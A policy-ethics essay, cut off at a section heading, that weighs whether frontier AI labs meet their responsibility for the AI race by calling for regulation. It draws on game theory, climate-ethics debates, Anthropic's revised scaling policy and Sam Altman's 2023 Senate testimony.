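# Does calling for AI regulation discharge a developer's share of responsibility for the AI race?

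## The argument that asking for rules is a lab's fair part

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and developers in China compete with them. Leaders of several of these companies warn that the systems they build could do catastrophic damage, and they continue to build them. When asked why, they tend to answer that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind while the others carried on, so only a rule that binds every developer can slow the field.

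Since 2023, AI labs have called for regulation in Senate testimony, open letters and essays. Some of them have also opposed or rewritten particular bills. So it is fair to ask whether a lab that urges regulation has met its share of responsibility for the AI race.

### Why a lab says it cannot slow down alone

The usual model of the labs' predicament is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, used it to describe a growing consensus that no single lab could slow down alone without losing out to its rivals. Suppose two labs can each slow down or race. Each most prefers to race while the other slows, then for both to slow, then for both to race, and least prefers to slow while the other races. Racing wins the market if the rival slows and avoids defeat if the rival races, so each lab races whatever it expects the other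 to do. Both then get a result they like less than slowing together. A law can help by penalizing racing heavily enough to make slowing the better choice for each lab.

This may not be the labs' real situation. Some of what they say fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each player would prefer to slow down if the others did too, but none can see what the others are doing. OpenAI complained in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). If that is the main obstacle, a lab can do a good deal before any law exists by letting outsiders check its conduct and report on it.

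In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that declining to build the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. His plan therefore leaves only some steps to Anthropic alone. The company lets in outside evaluators on its own initiative, but shared limits on the pace of progress need the whole industry, and some forms of coordination are legally awkward enough to need government support.

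A lab can still slow down on its own. OpenAI said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The labs claim that slowing down alone sets a lab back against its competitors and doesn't require anyone else to slow down.

### What it means to hold a share

Race responsibility is responsibility for the risks that arise when rival labs push each other to build faster than safety work allows. It includes both blame for what a lab has already added to the race and a duty to help now, whatever the lab did before. A lab can have one without the other. A lab that opened last month has added almost nothing to the race, but if it has money, skilled people and access to policymakers in Washington, it may owe as much help as anyone. A company that left the field two years ago may deserve blame but be unable to help.

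Amodei (2026) comes close to admitting that Anthropic has contributed to the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice, then adds that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. A speech to Congress cannot undo past acceleration, but it might go some way towards meeting the duty to help, which is the subject of the argument below. Past conduct still affects that duty, because someone who helped to cause a danger plausibly owes more towards removing it than a bystander does.

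A lab's share is its part of a joint responsibility, and nobody has a formula for calculating it. If shares were equal, a small lab would have to do as much as the leader. If they depended on contribution, the companies that pushed the pace hardest would have to do the most, and if they depended on ability, the companies that legislators listen to would. The choice between contribution and ability hardly matters for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since their shares would be large either way.

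The argument depends on what "discharge" means. Suppose Ann owes a friend $100, due on Friday. If she pays the $100, she has discharged the debt. If she pays $40, she has done part of what she owed and still owes $60. If her bank fails on Thursday and her account is frozen, she still owes the money but has an excuse, and her friend has no reason to blame her for missing the date, at least until the account reopens. If she gives $100 to a hospital instead of repaying her friend, she has at best offset a wrong, because the world may be no worse off but her friend still hasn't been repaid.

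"Our rivals would overtake us" works as an excuse. It explains why a lab has not slowed down, and it stops applying once the lab could bear the consequences of slowing down. Anthropic's founding case looks more like a claim to offset a wrong. Amodei writes that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He would presumably reply that building AI carefully is not wrong in the first place, so there is nothing to offset. He may be right, but evidence that a lab lowers the overall risk is not automatically evidence that it has done all it owed.

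### The argument in five steps

With those terms in place, the case for the labs looks like this.

1. The race creates serious risk, and each lab contributes to it.
2. No lab can end the race by stopping alone.
3. So each lab owes its part in securing a rule that binds all of them.
4. Publicly calling for regulation is doing that part.
5. So a lab that calls for regulation has discharged its share.

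This argument is a reconstruction, and its conclusion is an inference that a sympathetic reader might draw from what executives have said and done. They have stated the first two premises more or less in their own words. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that by September 2026 they increasingly saw a race that they could not safely slow by themselves. They have also done much of what premise 4 describes. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published detailed views in favour of regulating the frontier. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. More than a thousand employees of AI companies made that request, by The Next Web's count in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way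 to slow AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI rest their case on more than advocacy. Grande (2026) observed that when their leaders renewed their calls on 30 November, they also pointed to their own voluntary pauses.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. Premise 3 describes a promotional duty, which is a duty to help bring about a collective arrangement, such as a law, that solves a problem no one can solve alone. Such duties make sense when a lone sacrifice would achieve little. It would be odd to demand that a company ruin itself to no effect, yet give it no credit for working on the one thing that might succeed.

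Premise 3 can be challenged because a lab that cannot end the race by stopping may still be able to make it slower or safer, so it may owe restraint of its own in addition to working for a common rule. Premise 4 can be challenged because legislatures pass particular bills, and a lab can repeatedly call for regulation while working against each bill.

Some legislators already make a version of the complaint about premise 4. After Amodei published his second essay, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to outlaw superintelligent AI, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). This is a little unfair to Amodei, since his essay outlined a law, but it is a reasonable objection to premise 4.

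### A factory owner and her petition

A hypothetical factory owner and her four competitors empty waste into a river. Filters are so expensive that whoever installs them first will lose business to the others. She petitions the legislature to require them in every factory, but keeps polluting in the meantime. When a legislator introduces a bill, she lobbies against it.

The petition fulfills only part of her duty to help, because she could also persuade her competitors to join her, pay for water tests, or testify for the bill when it comes. She has at most a partial excuse for the pollution in the meantime. It covers the waste she could not cut without losing the business, but not what a cheap filter would have caught.

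The lobbying is harder to judge, because her reasons matter. If the bill would have moved the waste pipes to a spot above the village well, she can oppose it and press for a better one without betraying her petition. If she objects because she would have to buy a filter, her lobbying undoes the good her petition did. She also loses most of the benefit of her excuse that she could not stop without a law, because she helped make sure there was no law.

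So she hasn't discharged her responsibility on any version of the story, though it may also be wrong to call her a hypocrite before anyone has read the bill. The labs' nearest equivalent to that bill is SB 1047, the California measure on catastrophic risks from large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

The comparison is imperfect. Chemists can measure what waste does to a river, while the size of the risk from AI is in dispute. Anthropic also claims, roughly, that AI would be riskier without it in the industry, and the factory owner makes no such claim about the river. If Anthropic is right, it has a better case than she does for staying in business, but that would not help either of them justify lobbying against a sound bill.

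### Trying and succeeding

A lab could do everything that anyone could ask, and Congress could still pass nothing. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings in September as running into political intransigence in Washington. Opponents of the labs' proposals also have arguments. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. He argues that giant companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that start-ups cannot, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

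If a lab's duty is to get regulation passed, it cannot meet that duty until Congress acts, which seems too harsh because the lab has no vote there. If its duty is only to try, a press release might be enough, which seems far too easy.

A lab's conduct affects the chance that a binding rule passes, but the conduct of legislators, voters and rival companies probably affects it more. A duty to try is therefore best understood as a duty about how much the lab itself raises or lowers that chance, compared with what it could have done. To take invented numbers, a lab that raises the chance from 10 to 15 per cent has made a difference even if nothing passes. If a lab's public call adds one percentage point but its lobbying against the resulting bill takes away five, it has made things worse by four points, even if some law passes anyway.

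The record on how far a company can move *p* is mixed, but it suggests that blocking a law is easier than passing one. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, recounts that Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful effort in 2025 to strip a chip-export measure from the annual defence bill. (Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train models, and is not one of the frontier developers at issue here.) But *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the industry lost a fight over state AI laws in the Senate and failed to get a broad AI law vetoed in Connecticut. A lab cannot guarantee that a law will pass, but it can choose whether to work against one, so "Congress would never have acted" is a much better defence for a lab that supported a workable bill than for one that fought it.

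### State bills, federal bills and preemption

Either a state or Congress could pass a binding rule. A state law applies to companies that do business in that state, while a federal law applies nationwide and can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Congress can bar states from adding their own duties, or it can set a minimum standard that overrides only weaker state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the main positions. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that even a three-year bar on state action is "a lifetime in AI". A call for federal rules is therefore ambiguous on its own, because the caller may want stronger rules than a state can provide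 or may want to override the rules states have already passed.

### Dates, and federal law in December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei testifies to the Senate |
| 7 February 2024 | State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
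| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
| 20 March 2026 | White House publishes a framework for a national standard |
| 4 June 2026 | Nextgov reports a House draft with three years of preemption |
| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 29 September 2026 | Labs sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
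| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan publishes an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei and OpenAI publish new proposals |

Two days after those November proposals, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". The September accord was voluntary. Washington's efforts to override state AI laws had not produced a statute either. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the main attempts of the past year as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement.

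The federal bill closest to what the labs say they want was the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone piece of a broader package, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. It would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The broader package began as the June draft, covered in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, proposed replacing that bar with a federal minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican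 co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes and that she was prepared to go ahead without him.

Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass the broader package before the end of the year, as Townhall reported in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). Two of the three panellists Keith heard on 1 December did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. The third, Schruers, expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be. The Democratic majorities that take over in January may improve the odds, though their leaders had not decided which committees would handle AI. The AI measures closest to passing were three bills on chip and equipment exports. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

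## Whether working for a common rule replaces slowing down oneself

A lab that wants a binding federal law still has to decide how fast to build while none is in force. Premise 3 of the argument above leaves open whether working for a common rule replaces slowing down or is required in addition to it. Philosophers have debated the same choice for about twenty years, mostly using the example of people who drive large cars and worry about the climate.

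### The herder and the Sunday driver

The philosopher Baylor Johnson defends the first answer in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003). In a tragedy of the commons, many people together ruin a shared resource, although no one's use would do any harm by itself. The usual example is a group of herders on a common pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the meat and milk but shares the damage to the grass with everyone else. If she removes an animal, she bears the whole loss and gets back only a sliver of the benefit, and her neighbour's sheep can eat the grass she saved. In Johnson's table for a pasture with 100 animals, she loses 1 unit by removing one and gets back 1/100 of a unit.

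Johnson concludes that the herder has no duty to shrink her herd alone. Her only reason to do so would be to save the pasture, and she can't reasonably expect that to work. Her first obligation is to work for an agreement that limits everyone's herd, which in modern cases usually means a law or a treaty. Once the agreement is working, she must keep to it, even if she suspects that others are cheating. Organising also avoids the main weakness of lone restraint, which is that a neighbour's sheep can eat the grass she spares.

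He describes the duty to organise as an imperfect duty, Kant's term for a duty with no fixed amount. Nobody can say exactly how many evenings the herder must give to it. A lab that hopes it has discharged such a duty will therefore find it hard to show that one speech, or ten, was enough.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) reaches a similar position in *It's Not My Fault*. He considers the moral principles that might oblige a person to cut her own greenhouse gas emissions and concludes that none does. He argues that one joyride is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, and that nobody suffers more because of it. But he thinks people do have a duty to get their governments to act. He writes that it is "better to enjoy your Sunday driving while working to change the law" so that such driving becomes illegal (quoted in Freiman 2023, *Is It All For Nothing?*). AI labs say something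 similar about continuing their training runs while calling for regulation.

### What a penalty changes and what a promise changes

Whether a lone sacrifice is pointless depends on the payoffs, so numbers are useful for comparing the two games introduced earlier. In each game, two labs choose whether to restrain themselves or race. In the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table gives one lab's payoffs, with a third row for a law that subtracts 2 from the payoff of any lab that races.

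| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains | 3 | 1 |
| Lab races | 4 | 2 |
| Lab races and pays the penalty | 2 | 0 |

Without the law, a lab does better by racing, whether the other lab holds back (4 to 3) or races (2 to 1). Racing is therefore what game theorists call the dominant strategy, and the labs end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. With the penalty, restraint is dominant, by 3 to 2 if the other lab holds back and by 1 to 0 if it races, so both labs get 3.

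In this example, any penalty above 1 would deter racing if labs expected to incur it for racing. If regulators catch only two racers in five, a penalty of 2 lowers a racer's payoff by 0.8 on average, which is too little to deter racing. The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If it applies to only one, that lab restrains itself and gets 1 while the other races and gets 4, which is the result the labs say they fear from slowing down alone.

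A promise that nothing enforces is of little use here. Suppose the first lab promises to restrain itself as long as the second does. Once the second complies, the first gets 4 by breaking its promise and only 3 by keeping it, and the second lab can work this out in advance.

Repetition partly solves this problem, because labs train one model after another and each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose both restrain themselves until one of them races, after which both race permanently. The lab that breaks the truce gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. A lab therefore does at least as well by keeping the truce if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. But this works only if each lab can see what the other is doing. The truce also fails if one lab believes that its next model will win the race outright,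 because it then expects no later rounds in which to lose points.

The assurance version changes only two of the numbers.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains | 4 | 1 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Now the better choice depends on the rival. If *q* is the first lab's estimate of the chance that the second will show restraint, then restraint is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Restraint is better whenever *q* is more than a half. The labs can therefore both choose restraint without the threat of fines, provided each has enough evidence about the other to raise its estimate above a half. A conditional promise ("we will hold back if you do, and you may check") can provide that evidence. The promise is credible because a lab that sees its rival hold back has nothing to gain by breaking it.

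What a lab does before a rule arrives is better evidence of which game it thinks it is in than its call for regulation. In both games, every lab is better off under a rule that restrains them all than in a race, so a lab in either could sincerely ask for one. But if a lab believes that its rivals would also hold back, given some assurance, we should expect it to make conditional promises and let outsiders check that it keeps them.

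### Hourdequin's reply and Johnson's concession

Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010). She agrees that everyone should work for a political solution to climate change, but argues that anyone really committed to one will also cut their own emissions. She writes that integrity recommends "congruence between one's actions and positions at the personal and political level" (quoted in Hedberg, *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, 2018). Hedberg illustrates the opposite with a plantation owner who campaigns to abolish slavery while keeping slaves.

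Hedberg argues that people ought to work towards a collective solution and to live with integrity. Someone who does both, he concludes, will also reduce her own emissions, unless she is already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect of her. He allows exceptions. Al Gore may fly around the country to warn people about climate change, because those emissions serve the larger cause. An activist may neglect her own carbon footprint if attending to it would make her a worse activist, and nobody has to cut emissions they need to survive.

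A lab could claim two of these exceptions. It could say that building frontier models gives it the knowledge and standing to argue for rules, much as flying gets Gore to his lectures, and that slowing down threatens its survival. But Gore's exception covers only the flights he needs for his lectures. Similarly, a lab could excuse the models it needs to study the dangers or keep lawmakers' attention, but it would have trouble justifying every commercial release that way. As for survival, Hedberg has people and their families in mind. A company's collapse is a real loss to its staff and investors, but it's hard to see why it should count for as much.

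A company has no inner life to keep in harmony, so integrity may also seem an odd thing to ask of it, but Hourdequin's other reason for valuing integrity applies to companies more easily. When people see a gap between someone's public positions and her private choices, they start to doubt that she means what she says. Outsiders likewise compare a lab's policy team with its training team, which both answer to the same chief executive. Johnson had already accepted a similar point in 2003. He thinks the charge of hypocrisy is mistaken, but since many people believe it, an organiser may have to restrain herself to convince them she is sincere.

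In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), Johnson went further and agreed with Hourdequin that people have an obligation to reduce their own emissions. In his view, they owe only limited reductions, which need not reach the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. These reductions serve the primary duty to organise and support a collective scheme.

Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, replied that the remaining disagreement was about how much good personal reductions do. Johnson worried that attention to personal reductions would draw effort away from agreements. Hourdequin thinks they communicate something to other people and can make a collective action problem easier to solve by changing its structure. People who expect cooperation and trust others to return it solve such problems far more readily than the players in traditional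 game theory do, so she wants moral norms that encourage restraint.

If one lab in the assurance game visibly holds back, its rival has reason to raise its estimate of *q*, and will hold back too if that estimate passes a half. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, holding back doesn't change the rival's choice, since the rival races whatever it expects. So whether Hourdequin's claim about influence holds for labs depends on which game they are in, and on whether a rival can tell a real pause from one that is only announced.

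By 2011, neither side in this debate held that a person's only duty was to campaign for an agreement. This counts against reading premise 3 to mean that advocacy replaces restraint, although Johnson's version requires fairly little restraint.

### Mimicking, promoting and helping directly

The exchange leaves open what sort of restraint a person owes. In *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, Elizabeth Cripps uses two emergencies to ask what one person must do when the group fails to act. In the first, holidaymakers who don't know one another see a drowning child and can save the child only if most of them act together. In the second, hundreds of people crowd onto a bridge that holds fifty, and if it collapses it will injure children swimming below. In both cases, no one person can change the outcome.

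Cripps considers three kinds of duty. A mimicking duty is a duty to do what a fair and effective scheme would require if it existed. A promotional duty is the kind described in premise 3. A direct duty is a duty to aid the victims or reduce the harm oneself. She puts promotional duties first, for reasons of effectiveness, efficiency and fairness, and adds direct duties to them. She finds no convincing argument for putting mimicking first, but she accepts that cutting one's own emissions can be a necessary part of promotion, because people tend to dismiss campaigners who look like hypocrites.

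For a lab, mimicking would mean training no faster than a good law would allow, even though no such law exists yet. Promotion would include testimony, drafting and lobbying for a workable bill. Direct duties would include making its own models safer, paying for independent tests, and holding back a model that looks dangerous. Holding back a model is a way of slowing down, so restraint can be part of what a lab owes even if Cripps is right to give mimicking a low priority. Delaying a dangerous model prevents harm whether or not any scheme would have required the delay.

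Elizabeth Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees with Johnson's analysis but adds a stricter ground for the duty to seek an agreement. Johnson derives the duty from a general obligation to promote the common good, which binds bystanders as much as herders. Kahn also derives it from the duty to take reasonable precautions against harm, so anyone who would otherwise contribute to a harm of this kind must try to establish a collective solution. A herder who skips the herders' meeting therefore neglects a precaution against damage she is helping to cause, while a bystander who skips it fails to help. AI labs are in the herders' position, so on this account they have a duty to work for a common rule as a precaution against harm they would help cause.

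An unorganised crowd on a beach cannot have a duty to launch a rescue if it has no way of making decisions. The philosopher Stephanie Collins has argued that in such cases each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and that the group, once formed, has the duty to act. Labs are better placed to form such a group than people on a beach, because there are few of them, their executives know one another, and they have already signed joint letters. They would still need legal advice on competition law, but they could form a group able to set and check common limits without waiting for Congress to pass a statute.

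In *Climate Obligations and Social Norms*, Collins argues that while governments fail to act strongly enough on climate change, motivated and affluent people should try to change social norms, particularly by promoting norms against fossil fuels. Labs could try something similar with outside testing. If every lab came to regard releasing a model without it as disgraceful, a lab that did so would lose standing with its staff and customers even without a law. Such a norm would be much weaker than a statute, and a determined rival could ignore it, but a lab can start working on it today.

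Iris Marion Young's social connection model bears on how large a lab's share is. Under this model, everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they have done anything blameworthy, and they meet that responsibility by acting with others. Eizaguirre (2023), in *A Social Connection Model of Individual Responsibility to Face Climate Injustice*, builds on the model to explain what individuals owe in relation to climate change. Young developed the model with cases such as clothes made in sweatshops, where the shopper, the factory manager and the global retailer all take part. She thought their shares differed, partly because of their power to influence the process and partly because of their privilege, meaning how much they gain from it. A large retailer, for example, can change factory conditions in ways a shopper can't.

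A leading lab can influence the pace of the field and the content of bills, and it earns money and prestige from the race, so Young's model gives it a large share of responsibility. The model doesn't settle whether the lab should meet that responsibility by lobbying or by slowing down. Because Young strongly emphasizes collective action, Johnson could accept most of what she says.

### A lab is a very large herder

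Most of these arguments concern people whose own contribution is tiny. Freiman, adapting an image from Sinnott-Armstrong, compares the joyrider to someone who pours a thimbleful of water into a flood, which leaves the town no worse off. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong 2018) defends the same view again, but only for "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas emitted for enjoyment. A handful of companies set the pace of frontier AI, and unlike a joyrider, a company that releases a stronger model changes what the others think they have to do next.

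In a parenthesis, Johnson exempts the atypical case in which one person's use is large enough to damage the commons whatever the others do. An executive who warns that his own company's models could do catastrophic damage is describing such a case. If one model could cause a catastrophe by itself, the duty not to release it without safeguards doesn't depend on a law or on what rivals do. Johnson's argument can then apply only to the pressure that a lab puts on its rivals, and even there the lab is one of perhaps six and accounts for a large share of the pressure.

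Sinnott-Armstrong must also account for acts that cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with someone inside, five are already pushing, and a sixth joins in. The sixth helps to cause the death, though it would have happened without him. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that the sixth man intends the harm and is doing something unusual, while the joyrider does neither. Labs don't intend harm either, but training a frontier model is among the most unusual commercial activities, since very few companies could pay for it. By his own test, a lab has a weaker claim than a driver to count as a background condition rather than a cause.

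Freiman raises a problem for anyone who thinks futility excuses people from private restraint but not from political action. One voter has roughly a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and a protest would be just as effective with one marcher fewer. If futility cancels the duty to drive less, it should cancel the duty to campaign too. He takes no position on whether futility cancels these duties, but argues that it cancels both or neither.

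Lawmakers listen to a leading lab, largely because of the models it builds, so its lobbying is not futile. It would therefore be strange for the lab to claim that it has great influence in Washington but hardly any in the market. Both claims could be true, since a company might have real influence over a bill while its rivals would replace any work it stopped doing. But then the lab is relying on a claim about its rivals, and it can no longer say that its own contribution is too small to matter.

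Restraint would still be expensive for a lab, but Johnson doesn't think a large loss is always an excuse. He imagines people who each throw a pebble onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent man. No single pebble hurts him, and no one thrower can save him by abstaining. Johnson needs to explain why this is wrong when grazing one more sheep is not. One difference he considers is that herders lose a lot by holding back. He decides that a large loss with little prospect of success "diminishes but does not by itself remove" the obligation. He gives little weight to missing out on a reward but much more to a serious sacrifice. By that standard, a lab has a weaker excuse if slowing down would lose it a quarter's growth than if slowing down would bankrupt it.

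For him, the main difference is that people already agree that nobody should contribute to an innocent person's death, but have not yet agreed on what is permissible in a commons that has only recently come under threat. AI resembles both cases. People have not agreed on how fast anyone may train a model, but they have long agreed that nobody should expose strangers to serious danger. Whether that agreement already covers what labs do depends on how big the danger is, which people dispute.

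### The claim that a less careful rival would take the lead

The labs have a better reply than that each one contributes little to the race. They say that a careful lab that pauses alone hands the lead to rivals who take fewer precautions. Johnson's pebble example has a similar version, in which a dictator pays for every pebble thrown, so less scrupulous people pick up and throw whatever the others drop. Anyone who abstains then gives up the pay without helping the victim.

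If the labs are right that pausing would raise the overall risk, they have no duty to pause, and they are justified in carrying on rather than merely excused.

Every lab can say this about the others, but at least some of them must be wrong, since they cannot all be more careful than one another. A company is also badly placed to judge how it compares with its competitors. The reply further assumes that a pause by the leader wouldn't slow its rivals down. But Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. If so, a pause by the leader would give the companies behind it less to copy and less reason to hurry, though they would no doubt gain some of its customers and some of the computer chips it would have bought.

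A lab can slow down without stopping. With a six-month lead, it could spend two months on safety tests and still be four months ahead. It could withhold one dangerous capability and sell the rest of the model. The reply is fairly convincing when a careful lab is level with a reckless one and the only alternative is a complete halt. It's much less convincing when the lab is well ahead, or when its closest rivals are about as careful as it is. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, which the company said was costly, also suggests that a leading lab can survive a short stop.

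### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised this kind of restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the protections each level would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

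Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

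This is close to the reasoning of Johnson's herder, and the layout of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits it. The first section after the introduction gives safety recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own safety roadmap, risk reports, and provisions for outside reviewers follow. In Cripps's terms, Anthropic gave up something like a mimicking duty and kept promotional and direct ones. The outside reviews may also be an example of what Johnson calls pioneering, which is trying out an arrangement before anyone requires it and so finding out whether it works.

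Holden Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended Anthropic's move away from hard commitments. He expected the move to upset some people, as the commitments had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

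That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word. It also means the original pledge was worth less than many people thought, because a pledge that a company can withdraw under competitive pressure gives little protection against that pressure. Anthropic therefore deserves less credit for making it.

A more serious criticism is that if a lab pauses only when it has a significant lead, two labs that are level will both keep going, even though the temptation to skip safety work is greatest in a close race. The old escape clause, as Karnofsky describes it, depended on whether other developers were keeping similar commitments. That made the policy a little like the conditional promise in the assurance game, since a rival could help keep the pledge in force by matching it. Under the new condition, a rival has no commitment to match, and however careful it is, it removes Anthropic's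 reason to pause by catching up. A pledge to pause whenever the main rivals verifiably paused too would have addressed the worry about falling behind without this drawback.

The old pledge also applied to models that lacked adequate protections. The commons argument is weakest here, because the danger would come from Anthropic's own model as well as from everyone's combined pace. Anthropic could answer that if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the public will face the danger anyway. That may be true, but the sixth man at the cliff could say the same. Anthropic's best response is that, unlike him, it makes the others push less hard by being there. Outsiders would need evidence of that influence before accepting this response.

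After dropping its pledge, Anthropic was still free to pause, but its rivals could no longer count on it to do so when the race was close. The newsletter Transformer (2026) titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. That turned out to be too strong, since by November Anthropic was citing a voluntary pause of its own as a reason to take its proposals seriously.

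## General calls for regulation: Senate testimony and open letters

Premise 4 treats a public call for regulation as a lab's part in securing a binding rule, but some calls commit the caller to much more than others. The factory owner could petition the legislature to do something about the river, or she could ask it to fine any factory that runs without a filter after January. If she later opposed a filter bill, she would be contradicting the second petition, but the first is vague enough to be compatible with almost anything she does. The labs have made both kinds of call, and Sam Altman made one of the most detailed in May 2023.

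### What Altman asked the Senate for

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May 2023 at the first in a series of Senate subcommittee hearings on AI. In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government "should consider" licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted companies to test their models before release, with outside help, and publish the results. He did not say which agency should be in charge, where the threshold lay or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

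Altman went much further when senators questioned him, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He then proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit companies against those standards. Senator Lindsey Graham had already asked him about an agency that could put a company out of business by revoking its licence, and Altman had replied that an agency should clearly have that power.

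Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on the threshold for licensing. Altman said the easiest measure would be the computing power used to train a model, although the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do. His two offhand examples were manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. Under his proposal, start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for far more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time.

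This is a fairly complete sketch of a law. Altman had proposed licensing in his opening statement, but senators supplied some of the rest. Graham raised the power to take a licence away before Altman did, and Senator Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. But Altman was free to disagree, as another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, did. She told Graham that she didn't think AI needed its own agency, and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

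Altman's follow-up was vaguer. Kennedy asked him in writing for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before release. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, answered on 22 June by describing OpenAI's own review process, in which the company sometimes sets numerical targets and sometimes relies on broader judgement. He still supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, but said that how to define them was an open question. His answer to Kennedy on what Congress should do mentioned neither a new agency nor the power to revoke a licence. Five weeks is a short time to design a licensing scheme, and the threshold is hard to define, but he could have developed the two possible thresholds he had named under questioning.

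### What Amodei asked the Senate for

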